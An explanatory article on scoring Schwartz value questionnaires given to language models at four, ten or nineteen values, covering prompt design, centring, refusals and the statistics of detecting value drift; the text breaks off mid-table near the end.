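# Four, Ten or Nineteen Values: Schwartz Questionnaires Applied to Language Models

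## Schwartz's theory of values and its three levels

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out in 1992 to identify basic values that people in every society recognise but rank differently. Most of his questionnaires describe people who care about some goal, such as wealth or tradition, and ask respondents how much they resemble each person. Averaging the ratings for each value gives its score. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and report the scores as each model's value profile, or order of priorities.

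Schwartz's theory can be applied at three levels of detail, with four, ten or nineteen values, and a researcher's conclusions can depend on the level used. Suppose a model answers a questionnaire twice, some months apart. Its ratings first average 4 out of 6 on obeying rules and 5 on not upsetting other people. The second time, the averages are 5 and 4, and every other answer is the same. With nineteen values, the profile has changed, because two values have moved a full point in opposite directions. With ten, both belong to a single value, conformity, which averages 4.5 each time, so the profile is unchanged. Which result to believe depends on what a value is supposed to be and whether the two kinds of conformity are really distinct.

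### Values as a circle

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or group. Someone who values security, for example, values it at home, at work and when voting. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) lists further features, two of which are relevant to any claim that values have shifted. Values influence behaviour through trade-offs, so a value's influence depends on its importance relative to competing values. People also hold their values in a relatively enduring order of importance.

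Schwartz derives the values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and do well. A language model has no body to keep alive, and this derivation doesn't imply that a model would have the same values or arrange them in the same way. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues therefore use the term "value-like constructs" in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), for which they gave one of the questionnaires to four chatbots.

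Schwartz's original theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, where neighbouring values express compatible motives and values on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction is independent thought and action. Next to it comes stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge), then hedonism (pleasure for oneself) and achievement (success by the standards of one's society). Power is control over people and resources. Security is the safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society. Conformity and tradition share the next part of the circle. Conformity is holding back impulses that would upset others or break social norms, and tradition is respect for the customs of one's culture or religion. Benevolence is care for the people one deals with often. Universalism, which is understanding and protection for all people and for nature, sits between benevolence and self-direction.

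Defying an authority, for example, serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity, on the opposite side of the circle. Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism as near-universal. The four higher-order values summarize these oppositions on two axes. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own interests, opposes self-transcendence, which puts others' interests first.

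Schwartz compares the circle to the colour wheel, where each hue shades into the next. The borders between values are therefore a matter of convention, and in 1992 he called his own division of the space "arbitrary". Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, repeats that a researcher may cut the circle into as many or as few values as is useful. So the theory has no single true number of values, whether four, ten or nineteen. But it does predict a pattern in the scores. If religiosity goes with high tradition scores, its correlation with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle and be lowest at hedonism. A break in that pattern suggests that more than one kind of motive is at work. The two kinds of conformity above are an example of such a break, because they are neighbours on the circle but move in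 opposite directions.

### From ten values to nineteen

The 2012 revision began with a practical problem. Schwartz had chosen varied questions to cover the full breadth of a value such as security, and answers to varied questions correlate weakly with one another. A single score for a broad value could also hide which part of it explained a finding. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, one part of security, concern for the stability of society, strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while another part, concern for one's own safety, did not predict it at all.

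To find where to cut, the team reread the definition of each value for separate components and then looked for those components in old data. They had maps of questionnaire items for 344 samples from 83 countries, on which items lie close together if people tend to rate them alike. They also had four studies using confirmatory factor analysis, a statistical test of whether items group as a theory predicts. Six of the ten values came apart:

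- self-direction, into thought and action;
- power, into dominance over people and control of resources;
- security, into personal and societal;
- conformity, into rules and interpersonal;
- benevolence, into caring and dependability;
- universalism, into concern for all people, protection of nature, and tolerance.

Stimulation and achievement also had definitions with several parts, but the data did not support dividing them. Hedonism and tradition each had only one component. Dividing the other six values produced thirteen narrower ones, which makes seventeen with the four left whole.

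Some divisions had stronger support than others. For self-direction, the maps and the factor analyses agreed. For conformity, the maps put rule-following items nearer to security and interpersonal items nearer to the self-transcendence values, which favours a split. But only one factor analysis found the two expected kinds. Another found a single conformity factor, and a third found two factors that paired the items differently. Schwartz and colleagues kept the distinction and sharpened it by removing informal social norms from the definition of the rules value. They first proposed dependability only tentatively.

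The last two values, face and humility, came from the borders between the original ones. Face means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation. The original definition of power included status and prestige, but the items about public image lay closer to security than to power on the maps. This makes sense because a good reputation protects a person from attack as well as helping them control others. Humility means recognizing one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. None of the original definitions included it, but some items meant for tradition unintentionally measured it, such as one about being modest and not drawing attention to oneself. Those items often separated from the ones about custom and religion, and tradition had the lowest internal consistency of the ten values.

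The table follows Schwartz in matching the levels.

| Four higher-order values | Ten basic values | Nineteen refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Self-direction of thought; self-direction of action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Border of openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
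| Self-enhancement | Power | Dominance; resources |
| Border of self-enhancement and conservation | None of its own | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Personal security; societal security |
| Conservation | Tradition | Tradition |
| Conservation | Conformity | Conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity |
| Border of conservation and self-transcendence | None of its own | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
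| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Concern; nature; tolerance |

In Schwartz's key, hedonism, face and humility lie on the borders between the four higher-order values, so anyone who computes four scores has to assign them to one side or leave them out. In each of 49 cultural groups, Schwartz and Cieciuch correlated each border value with its two neighbours, and they assigned it to the neighbour with the higher correlation in most groups. This placed hedonism in openness to change, face in conservation and humility in self-transcendence. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which uses the Polish version of the questionnaire, instead counts face as self-enhancement and humility as conservation, as does the table in Hadar-Shoval and colleagues.

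Counting face as part of self-enhancement changes the group's score even when respondents' answers stay the same. Schwartz and Cieciuch report the median importance of each value across their 49 groups, relative to a respondent's average rating. Achievement is at 0.08, control of resources at −1.33 and dominance at −1.40, so self-enhancement averages about −0.88. Including face, which is at 0.05, raises the average to −0.65.

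The ten-value level has the same difficulty, because neither face nor humility corresponds to one of the ten basic values. Schwartz and colleagues concluded in 2012 that face fits best with security and humility with conformity. Schwartz and Cieciuch built their ten scores by recombining the parts of the six divided values and keeping the four undivided ones, which leaves out face and humility. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues list face under power and humility under tradition. Security scores at the ten-value level can therefore be based on different questions in different studies.

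### Four questionnaires

In the oldest instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents directly rate abstract terms, such as "equality" for universalism, as guiding principles in their lives. Each term comes with a short explanation, and the scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Respondents first pick the most and least important values on the list as anchors. Adolescents and people with less schooling found the survey hard, so Schwartz turned to a less direct method.

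The result was the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which does not contain the word "values". Each item describes a person by what matters to them. An item for hedonism, for example, describes someone who finds it important to have a good time. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them on a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Only two of the six options express dissimilarity. Most answers fall on the positive side because people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important, and the extra options there allow finer distinctions.

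| Questionnaire | Items | Form of an item | Items per value | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | Abstract term with explanation | More for broader values | Four, ten |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Two-sentence portrait | Three to six per basic value | Four, ten |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Two-sentence portrait | Two per basic value, three for universalism | Four, ten |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | One-sentence portrait | Three per refined value | Four, ten, nineteen |

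The two-sentence portraits have a known weakness, since a respondent may resemble the person in the first sentence but not in the second. The PVQ-RR, Schwartz's revised version for the nineteen values, avoids this by using one sentence. The PVQ-21 served for two decades as the Human Values Scale of the European Social Survey, a large recurring poll. In the version documented by GESIS, a German social-science institute, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", so a researcher has to invert the answers before scoring or the profile will be reversed.

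None of the four instruments specifies a situation. Schwartz intends the answers to reflect priorities that hold across situations, and he notes that a person's priorities at work or in the family may differ somewhat from these general ones. Researchers who want to measure values in one context can change the instructions.

### Detail in the questions and detail in the scoring

The number of items on a questionnaire does not determine the number of values in a profile. The Schwartz Value Survey and the PVQ-RR both have 57 items, but the first yields ten values and the second nineteen. From its twelfth round (2025–26), the European Social Survey replaces the PVQ-21 with a 20-item scale. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this scale can be scored as either ten or nineteen values. In the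 nineteen-value scoring, every value except achievement is measured by a single item, so a careless answer cannot be averaged out.

A questionnaire limits how finely values can be scored. PVQ-RR answers can be scored as nineteen values, and the manual *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016) gives rules for combining the same answers into ten values or the higher-order ones. Recovering the nineteen scores from a published ten-value profile requires the original ratings.

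The PVQ-40 falls in between. Schwartz designed it to measure ten values, but *Applying the refined values theory to past data* (2013) found several of the narrower values in PVQ-40 answers from 7,352 people in 13 countries. The questionnaire cannot measure all nineteen because, by Schwartz and colleagues' count, it has no item on face and only one each on resources and tolerance, and its benevolence items do not separate caring from dependability. It does have two items each on rule-following and interpersonal conformity, so a researcher with PVQ-40 data could have detected the shift in the opening example.

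The PVQ-21 would have given a third result. It has only two conformity items, one on following rules and one on behaving properly, and Schwartz and colleagues class both as compliance. If the model's ratings of rule-following rose while its ratings of not upsetting people fell, its PVQ-21 conformity score would probably rise, while its PVQ-RR conformity score, also at the ten-value level, would stay at 4.5. The two scores are equally coarse, so the difference comes from the questions. Comparing a ten-value study that uses one questionnaire with a nineteen-value study that uses another therefore mixes the effect of the scoring level with the effect of the questions.

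A clean comparison of the three levels requires scoring the same set of answers at each level. In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the full PVQ-RR ten times to each of four models (Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and coded the answers at all three levels.

### Scoring and centring

Here are fifteen invented PVQ-RR ratings for the five refined values that belong to conservation in every version of the key. In this example, the respondent's average over all 57 items is 4.0.

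| Refined value | Ratings | Raw score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Societal security | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Tradition | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Conformity to rules | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

The raw score is the mean of three ratings. At the ten-value level, the six security ratings average 4.5, the six conformity ratings average 4.5, and tradition stays at 2.0. At the four-value level, the conservation score is the mean of all fifteen ratings, 4.0. A researcher who instead averages the three basic values gets 3.67, because tradition then counts for a third of the score instead of a fifth. Researchers who report higher-order scores should state which method they used.

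Centring subtracts the respondent's average over all items, here 4.0, from every score. Researchers do this because people use rating scales differently. If a second respondent's answers are all exactly one point higher, that person seems from the raw scores to care more about everything. But the overall average is also one point higher, at 5.0, so the centred scores are identical to those in the table. The two respondents have the same priorities, and since Schwartz holds that values work through trade-offs, priorities are usually what a researcher wants to measure.

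Centring cannot change the order of the values within one set of answers, because it subtracts the same amount from each score. It matters when comparing two models, or one model on two occasions. It does not suit every analysis. Schwartz and colleagues used centred scores for average importance and simple correlations, but raw ratings for their factor analyses and maps.

Centring also removes any change shared by all the values. With three items for each value, the nineteen centred scores always add up to zero, so they cannot show that a model has come to rate all the values higher. Each centred score also depends on the ratings for the other values. If a model raises only its three ratings for tradition, by one point each, its overall average goes up by 3/57, or about 0.05. The centred tradition score then rises by 0.95, and each of the other eighteen falls by 0.05 although the ratings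 behind them are the same. In the opening example, the rise in one kind of conformity and the fall in the other leave the overall average unchanged, so both scores still move by a full point after centring.

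## How the questionnaires are given to language models

A person filling in the PVQ-RR sees 57 short portraits with six boxes beside each. A language model gets the same material as text in a prompt. The researcher decides how to phrase the instruction, which pronouns the portraits use, what form the answer takes, what to do with a reply that contains no rating, and how to handle repetition and scoring. Researchers make these choices differently, so two studies can report different values for similar models even when they use the same questionnaire.

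### The instruction

The simplest instruction treats the model as the respondent. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) used a basic prompt instructing the model to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each person described "is like you", without explaining its reasoning. The meaning of "you" is unclear here. Developers train a chat model to write as an assistant with a certain character, and the ratings may describe that character or only the model's estimate of how such an assistant ought to answer. A researcher could test this by asking twice, once plainly and once with a request to answer as the developer would want. If the two sets of ratings match, the plain version may measure little more than how well the model has learned its developer's intentions.

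Many researchers instead ask the model to answer as a persona, a character described in the prompt. Rozen and colleagues tried four kinds: a title and surname, a demographic description, a short biography written by a model, and a "value anchor", such as a person who cares about obeying all rules and laws. Personas give researchers the many different respondents they need to calculate how values correlate. The basic prompt produced either almost no variation between runs or inconsistent answers to questions about the same value.

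The drawback is that the scores now depend on which personas are used. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) drew each attribute of its personas at random. One example persona was born in Romania, lives in Uruguay, has an income level of 9 out of 10, has only early childhood education and does semi-skilled work. An average over 200 such personas describes how a model plays an invented population, and it describes the model itself only to the extent that the answers stay the same across personas.

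Whether a small error in a persona prompt matters can also depend on how many values are used. Rozen and colleagues' list of value anchors swaps the descriptions of dominance and resources, so the dominance anchor is about money and possessions and the resources anchor is about authority over others. This would put two groups of personas under the wrong heading with nineteen values, but not with ten, because both anchors then belong to power.

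A model can also answer on behalf of a real person. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had a model predict how 20 people would fill in the PVQ-RR, based on a month of their conversations with a chatbot. Compared with the participants' own answers, the model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Such scores measure how well a model predicts its users' answers, so they don't belong in a comparison of models' own profiles.

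### The items and their pronouns

The PVQ-RR has a male version ("important to him") and a female one. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) gave both to six English-language models and found mostly small differences. The largest was for DeBERTa, which scored noticeably higher on achievement when the portraits were of men. Rozen and colleagues used each version for half of their runs. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the items of two older questionnaires with "they" and "them".

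Lee and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "you", which changes the task. Schwartz designed the portraits so that respondents compare themselves with somebody else instead of rating their own values directly. In the reworded version, the model has to judge how much "that person" is like it, but the statement that follows is about what is important to "you", so there is no other person to compare with.

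The replacement was also incomplete. In one item listed in the paper's appendix, it is important to you that no one should ever shame "him". This item is supposed to measure face, but it now describes concern for another person's reputation. Face has only three items, so this one makes up a third of its score.

### Answer options and item order

Language models can favour an option because of its position in the list. Song and colleagues therefore presented the answer scale twice, once from high to low and once from low to high, and averaged the ratings. If a model favours the last option, the errors in the two versions go in opposite directions, and averaging removes most of them. With one fixed order, researchers have to rely on centring, which removes the bias only if it is equally strong for every item, and it may well be stronger for items on which the model has no clear answer. Shuffling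 the six options completely would also break the link between position and meaning, but the options would no longer look like a scale, and a model might misread them.

Lee and colleagues used lettered options in a fixed order. They tested the effect of order on a different instrument, the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, with 60 personas. Randomizing the order lowered the centred score for avoiding harm from 0.60 to 0.14 and raised fairness from −0.29 to 0.04. Purity replaced harm as the highest of the five scores. Lee and colleagues treat the result as evidence of robustness, citing a correlation of 0.77 between the two conditions, but a change in the highest score is a substantial effect for anyone who reads the scores as an order of priorities. The test does not show how much order affects the PVQ-RR.

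Researchers also choose whether to put all the items in one prompt, as Rozen and colleagues did in their main experiments. The model then writes 57 ratings in a row with the earlier ones in its context, so it can match later answers to earlier ones, much as a person can on a paper questionnaire. This makes it harder to test whether the three items for a value measure the same thing, since their ratings may agree only because the model repeated itself. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by putting one item in each prompt.

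A researcher can also present the items one at a time, collecting each answer before showing the next item. Rozen and colleagues compared this method with the single prompt on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Neither method consistently came closer to the human order of values. The difference was statistically significant for the larger model with the basic prompt (p = 0.004) but not for the smaller model with value anchors (p = 0.203). They left the commercial models out of this comparison because asking item by item costs more.

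### Sampled answers and probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable piece, while at higher temperatures it sometimes takes others.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 55% to a rating of 4 and 45% to a rating of 5. At temperature 0 the recorded rating is always 4. If an updated version of the model reverses the percentages, the recorded rating rises by a full point to 5, although the average rating implied by the probabilities rises only from 4.45 to 4.55. A researcher looking for drift at temperature 0 can therefore mistake a slight change for a large one, or miss a change that does not alter the most probable answer.

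Rozen and colleagues ran their experiments at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and Lee and colleagues kept each provider's default settings. Running the same prompt 300 times at temperature 0 mostly produces the same answers, so variation has to come from personas or changes in wording. Repeated runs at 0.7 show how much the ratings fluctuate by chance, and a change has to be larger than that fluctuation to count as real.

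Pellert and colleagues used zero-shot classification instead of sampling, with models older than today's chatbots, such as RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BART. For each item, the model estimates how probable it is that each of the six answer labels follows from the item's text, and the researchers combined these probabilities into scores. This method gives the same result each time, with no refusals or replies to interpret. It also allows a check on whether the model treats the labels as a scale. The researchers did not tell the models how the labels were ordered, yet they saw no obvious cases in which both extremes received high probabilities and the middle did not.

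The study left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, partly because their outputs vary and partly because a company can alter a model behind its interface without announcing it. The second reason matters for any study of drift, because without a fixed version to return to, a researcher cannot tell whether a changed profile comes from a new model or from a new filter on its output. The results therefore describe text classifiers rather than the assistants that people talk to. Most of these classifiers scored low on most of the ten values.

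Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, applied probabilities on a far larger scale, to 106 models, but without a Schwartz questionnaire. They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about religion, politics, work and family, and converted the answers into scores for the ten basic values. The score *v* of a model on value *k* is

*v*(*k*) = Σ over questions *q* of [ *w*(*q*, *k*) × Σ over options *a* of *P*(*a* | *q*) × *φ*(*a*, *k*) ]

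Here *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability the model gives to option *a* of question *q*, and *φ*(*a*, *k*) is the number of points that option earns for value *k*. The weight *w*(*q*, *k*) is +1 if agreeing with the question expresses the value, −1 if it expresses the reverse and 0 if the two are unrelated. For example, one question asks how important friends are, and its four options earn 1.00, 0.66, 0.33 and 0 points. If a model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%, the question contributes 0.60 + 0.198 + 0.033, or about 0.83. A single answer at temperature 0 would have contributed 1.00.

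Each question also came with one of 625 backgrounds, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy over five levels each (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). Each model therefore received about 150,000 queries. Varying the background shows how a score changes with the situation, which a single administration of the PVQ-RR cannot show.

The weak point is how questions are matched to values. Five language models voted on which of the ten values each question measures. For the question about friends, all five chose stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems a much closer match. A unanimous vote shows only that the five models agree, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as a sign of high confidence. Because the models chose from ten values, these data cannot be scored as nineteen without relabelling. *Value Portrait* (2025) also reports the ten values for several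 families of models, but derives them from realistic scenarios instead of survey questions.

### Replies without a usable rating

Researchers have to extract a rating from each sampled reply, which is easy when the model follows an instruction to reply only with numbers. In the study by Rozen and colleagues, almost every reply was usable, but Gemma 2 27B failed to give readable answers to the demographic prompt at temperature 0, so they dropped that condition. Lee and colleagues used a second language model, Claude 3 Haiku, to identify the chosen option in each reply. One of the researchers checked a set of its readings by hand and found 94.74% of those for the PVQ-RR correct, which would match 54 out of 57. The three misread items could all belong to the same refined value.

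A model may also decline to answer, for instance by writing that it has no personal values. The researcher can ask again, rephrase the instruction or record a missing answer. Asking again until a number appears replaces the model's usual response with a rarer one. Missing answers are unlikely to be spread evenly across the items. If a model refuses all three items about dominance but answers the three about resources, a nineteen-value profile has a visible gap, while a ten-value profile still shows a power score that now measures only the wish for wealth. Refusals also affect centring, because models tend to give dominance items low ratings, and leaving those items out raises the average that the researcher subtracts from every other score.

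### From 57 items to ten values

Pellert et al. and Lee et al. both gave models the 57-item PVQ-RR but reported ten values. To compare these scores with those from other studies, readers need to know how each team handled the face and humility items.

Pellert and colleagues refer to the standard scoring rules of each questionnaire. Lee and colleagues, in their appendix on scores, describe the PVQ-RR as a measure of ten dimensions. They average the ratings for each dimension and centre the result. They also code the six options from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, which does not affect the centred scores.

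The scores they publish suggest that they left face and humility out of the ten values. Centred ratings for all 57 items add up to zero, so if every item counted towards one of the ten values, multiplying each value's score by its number of items and adding up the results should also give zero. For Llama 3 8B and the first set of personas, the total is −2.7 if face counts as power and humility as tradition, as Hadar-Shoval and colleagues list them. It is −1.8 if face counts as security and humility as conformity, the placement Schwartz and colleagues favoured in 2012. If the researchers left both values out, the remaining 51 items add up to −0.9, and the six omitted items must have averaged about 0.15 above the model's mean rating. That figure is plausible, and leaving both values out fits the way Schwartz and Cieciuch built their ten scores. Unreadable replies could also have affected the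 totals, so omission is likely but not proven.

### The main studies

The table lists the main studies in order of publication.

| Study | Year | Models | Questionnaire | Administrations | Values reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellert and colleagues | 2024 | Six English-language text classifiers | PVQ-RR | Two per model (male and female wording) | Ten |
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues | 2024 | Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | PVQ-RR | Ten per model | Four, ten and nineteen |
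| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | Three Claude 3 models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Llama 3 models | PVQ-RR | Three sets of 200 personas per model | Ten |
| Rozen and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 2 models | PVQ-RR | 300 per prompt at each of two temperatures | Nineteen |
| Song and colleagues | 2025 | Eight open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3, GPT-OSS) | PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | Two per questionnaire (answer scale in both directions) | Ten |
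| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 106 models | 242 World Values Survey questions | 625 backgrounds per question | Ten |

The numbers of administrations can't be compared as sample sizes because they measure different things. Ten repeats of the same prompt measure chance variation, 200 personas measure how a model plays different characters, and 625 backgrounds measure its sensitivity to circumstances. The four studies that used the PVQ-RR tested only models released in 2024 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues included later models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but measured only ten values.

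### Separating the level from everything else

Comparing a PVQ-RR study with a PVQ-40 study doesn't reliably show what nineteen values add to ten. The two questionnaires also differ in wording and length, and the studies usually differ in their models and prompts, any of which could change the profiles.

Song and colleagues show how much results can depend on the questionnaire alone. They gave the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 to the same eight models with the same procedure and scored both as ten values. On average, a model's two rankings of the values had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.94 for Gemma 3 27B but only 0.42 for GPT-OSS 20B. Part of the disagreement may be noise, since the PVQ-21 has only two items for most values, but the number of values scored cannot explain it, because it was ten for both questionnaires.

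Even studies that use the same questionnaire can get conflicting results, as two PVQ-RR studies did for tradition. Tradition is a single value at both the ten-value and the nineteen-value level, so the choice of level should hardly affect its score. But Lee and colleagues, reporting ten values, found tradition above the model's average rating in 20 of 21 combinations of model and persona set. Rozen and colleagues, reporting nineteen, found it 0.52 to 2.01 points below average for all six of their models in every condition they tabulated.

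The closest pair of models is Llama 3 8B, which scored between 0.47 and 0.54 on tradition in the first study, and its successor Llama 3.1 8B, which scored between −1.28 and −2.01 in the second. Counting humility as part of tradition would still leave the successor below zero. The personas probably account for much of the gap. Lee and colleagues assigned a religious denomination to most of their personas and found that religion had a large effect on tradition scores. Rozen and colleagues gave their personas names or an emphasis on one value, but no stated religion. A reader who saw only the two published profiles could easily attribute the gap to the finer scoring.

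Scoring one set of PVQ-RR answers at all three levels keeps the model, wording, prompt and temperature identical for every profile. Scoring each repeat separately also shows how much the scores vary by chance at each level. To study drift, the researcher repeats the procedure unchanged on a second occasion and compares the results at each level.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues scored their answers at all three levels, but only once. Any team that has kept its item ratings from the PVQ-RR can do the same without questioning a model again.

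## What averaging does to a profile and to a measured change

Researchers reduce nineteen values to ten or four by averaging, so they can work out much of the effect before questioning any model. Averaging hides some changes and makes others easier to detect. How much it matters also depends on how they measure change.

### Three measures of change

Let *x*(*i*, *k*, *t*) be the centred score of respondent *i* on value *k* on occasion *t*, with *N* respondents and *K* values. A respondent can be a person, a model or a character that a model plays.

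Mean-level change is the average movement of one value across all respondents:

*M*(*k*) = (1/*N*) × Σ over respondents *i* of [ *x*(*i*, *k*, 2) − *x*(*i*, *k*, 1) ]

Rank-order stability also concerns one value, but it compares the order of the respondents. It is high if those who scored highest on tradition the first time still do so the second time:

*R*(*k*) = correlation, across respondents *i*, between *x*(*i*, *k*, 1) and *x*(*i*, *k*, 2)

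Ipsative stability concerns one respondent and compares the order of the values. It is high if someone who put benevolence above tradition, and tradition above power, still does:

*I*(*i*) = correlation, across values *k*, between *x*(*i*, *k*, 1) and *x*(*i*, *k*, 2)

For both kinds of stability, researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which replaces the scores with ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

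ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / [ *n*(*n*² − 1) ]

where *d* is the difference between an entry's two ranks and *n* is the number of entries. In rank-order stability the entries are respondents. In ipsative stability they are values, so *n* is four, ten or nineteen depending on the scoring level.

The measures can disagree. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used all three on surveys of 1,599 Dutch people over 12 years. The average importance of conformity did not change in any of the four generations they compared. But respondents' rankings on conformity in 2008 correlated at only 0.43 with their rankings in 2020, so many people had moved up or down relative to the others. Part of that movement is probably measurement error, because the conformity score came from only two items.

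Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, applied rank-order and ipsative stability to language models. They compared scores across simulated conversations on five topics, such as chess and grammar, instead of across two dates. They correlated the scores for each of the ten pairs of topics and averaged the correlations. For rank-order stability, they also averaged over the ten basic values. An overall figure of 0.4 could therefore mean ten values at 0.4 each, or four at 1.0 and six at zero.

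A single model answering as itself is a group of one, so rank-order stability does not apply to it, and its mean-level change is the difference between its two scores.

### Changes that cancel

In the opening example, opposite changes in the two kinds of conformity left basic conformity where it was. The same happens if conformity to rules rises by 0.6 and interpersonal conformity falls by 0.6, and the conservation score at the four-value level does not move either. (Three whole-number ratings can only move an average in steps of a third, but an average over ten runs can move by 0.6.)

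In general, the change *C* in a coarse score is a weighted sum of the changes *δ*(*j*) in its parts:

*C* = Σ over parts *j* of *w*(*j*) × *δ*(*j*)

If the weights are positive, add up to one and stay fixed, any change in the coarse score means that at least one part moved at least as far in the same direction. But parts can move while *C* stays at zero.

For parts with equal weights, there is also an exact formula for how much the coarse score misses:

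average of *δ*² = *C*² + variance of *δ* among the parts

The coarse score keeps *C*² and loses the variance. If both kinds of conformity rise by 0.6, it loses nothing. If only one rises by 0.6, it loses half of the mean squared change (0.09 out of 0.18). If they move by the same amount in opposite directions, it loses all of it.

Before centring, reducing nineteen values to ten loses nine independent patterns of change. In seven of them, the parts of a divided value move against each other. Each of the five values with two parts has one such pattern, and universalism, which has three parts, has two. The remaining two of the nine are changes in face and in humility, if the researcher leaves both out of the ten scores. Reducing nineteen values to four loses fifteen patterns.

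Personality research provides a real example of how a profile's level of detail affects measured change. For *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022) followed American students, 259 at the start, for about a year and a half. Their questionnaire measured five broad traits, each made up of two narrower ones, so the same answers produced both a five-trait and a ten-trait profile. They compared the students with simulated students who had not changed, and counted a profile as changed if it had moved further than measurement error alone would explain.

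Nguyen and colleagues first compared only the shape of the students' profiles, meaning the pattern of high and low traits once differences in overall level and spread are removed. By this measure, 35% of students had changed on the five broad traits and about half on the ten narrower ones. They point out that a five-trait profile cannot show assertiveness and enthusiasm changing differently, since both belong to extraversion. When they kept level and spread in the comparison, about half of the students had changed with either set of traits. Using ten traits therefore revealed more change only in shape, which is also what researchers look at when they read a value profile as an order of priorities.

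If the weights are fixed, a broad value's score can change only when the score for one of its parts changes. Missing answers alter the weights. If a model scores 2.0 on dominance and 3.0 on resources and later refuses the dominance items, its power score rises from 2.5 to 3.0, even though no rating has changed. Software can make this hard to notice. Corbelli's scoring function for the PVQ-40, in *R/pvq40.R*, skips missing ratings by default and averages the rest.

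The rule also applies to scores but not to rankings. Here is an invented case in which only personal security changes:

| Value | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Conformity to rules | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Interpersonal conformity | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Societal security | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Basic security | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Basic conformity | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The four refined values keep their order, so their rank correlation is 1. But among the basic values, security has moved above conformity. A coarse profile can therefore have lower ipsative stability than the refined profile it was averaged from.

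### Noise and the number of tests

Averaging also reduces noise, which favours coarse scores. Suppose each of the five refined values in self-transcendence rises by 0.20 between two versions of a model, with a standard error of 0.15. (Ten runs per version would give about this standard error if scores had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.34.) Each value then has *z* = 0.20/0.15 = 1.33. Chance alone produces a change at least that large about 18% of the time, so none of the five results is convincing.

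The mean of the five also rises by 0.20. If the errors are independent, its standard error is 0.15/√5, or 0.067, which gives *z* = 2.98 and a probability of about 0.3%. From the same ratings, the researcher finds a clear shift at the four-value level and none at the nineteen-value level.

Running more tests widens this gap. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level is 19% with four values, 40% with ten and 62% with nineteen. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required *z* from 1.96 to 2.50 for four values and to 3.01 for nineteen. Kovač and colleagues used a less strict correction, which controls the false discovery rate, when they compared 21 models in 210 pairs. It would not make the refined scores significant here, because five equal results out of nineteen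 would each need a p-value below 1.3%.

Whether coarse or fine scoring is more sensitive depends on how many values change together. The table uses the same standard errors and the Bonferroni thresholds, and assumes that the other self-transcendence values do not change.

| How many of the five values rise | Rise needed to detect one in its own refined score | Rise in each needed to detect the shift in self-transcendence |
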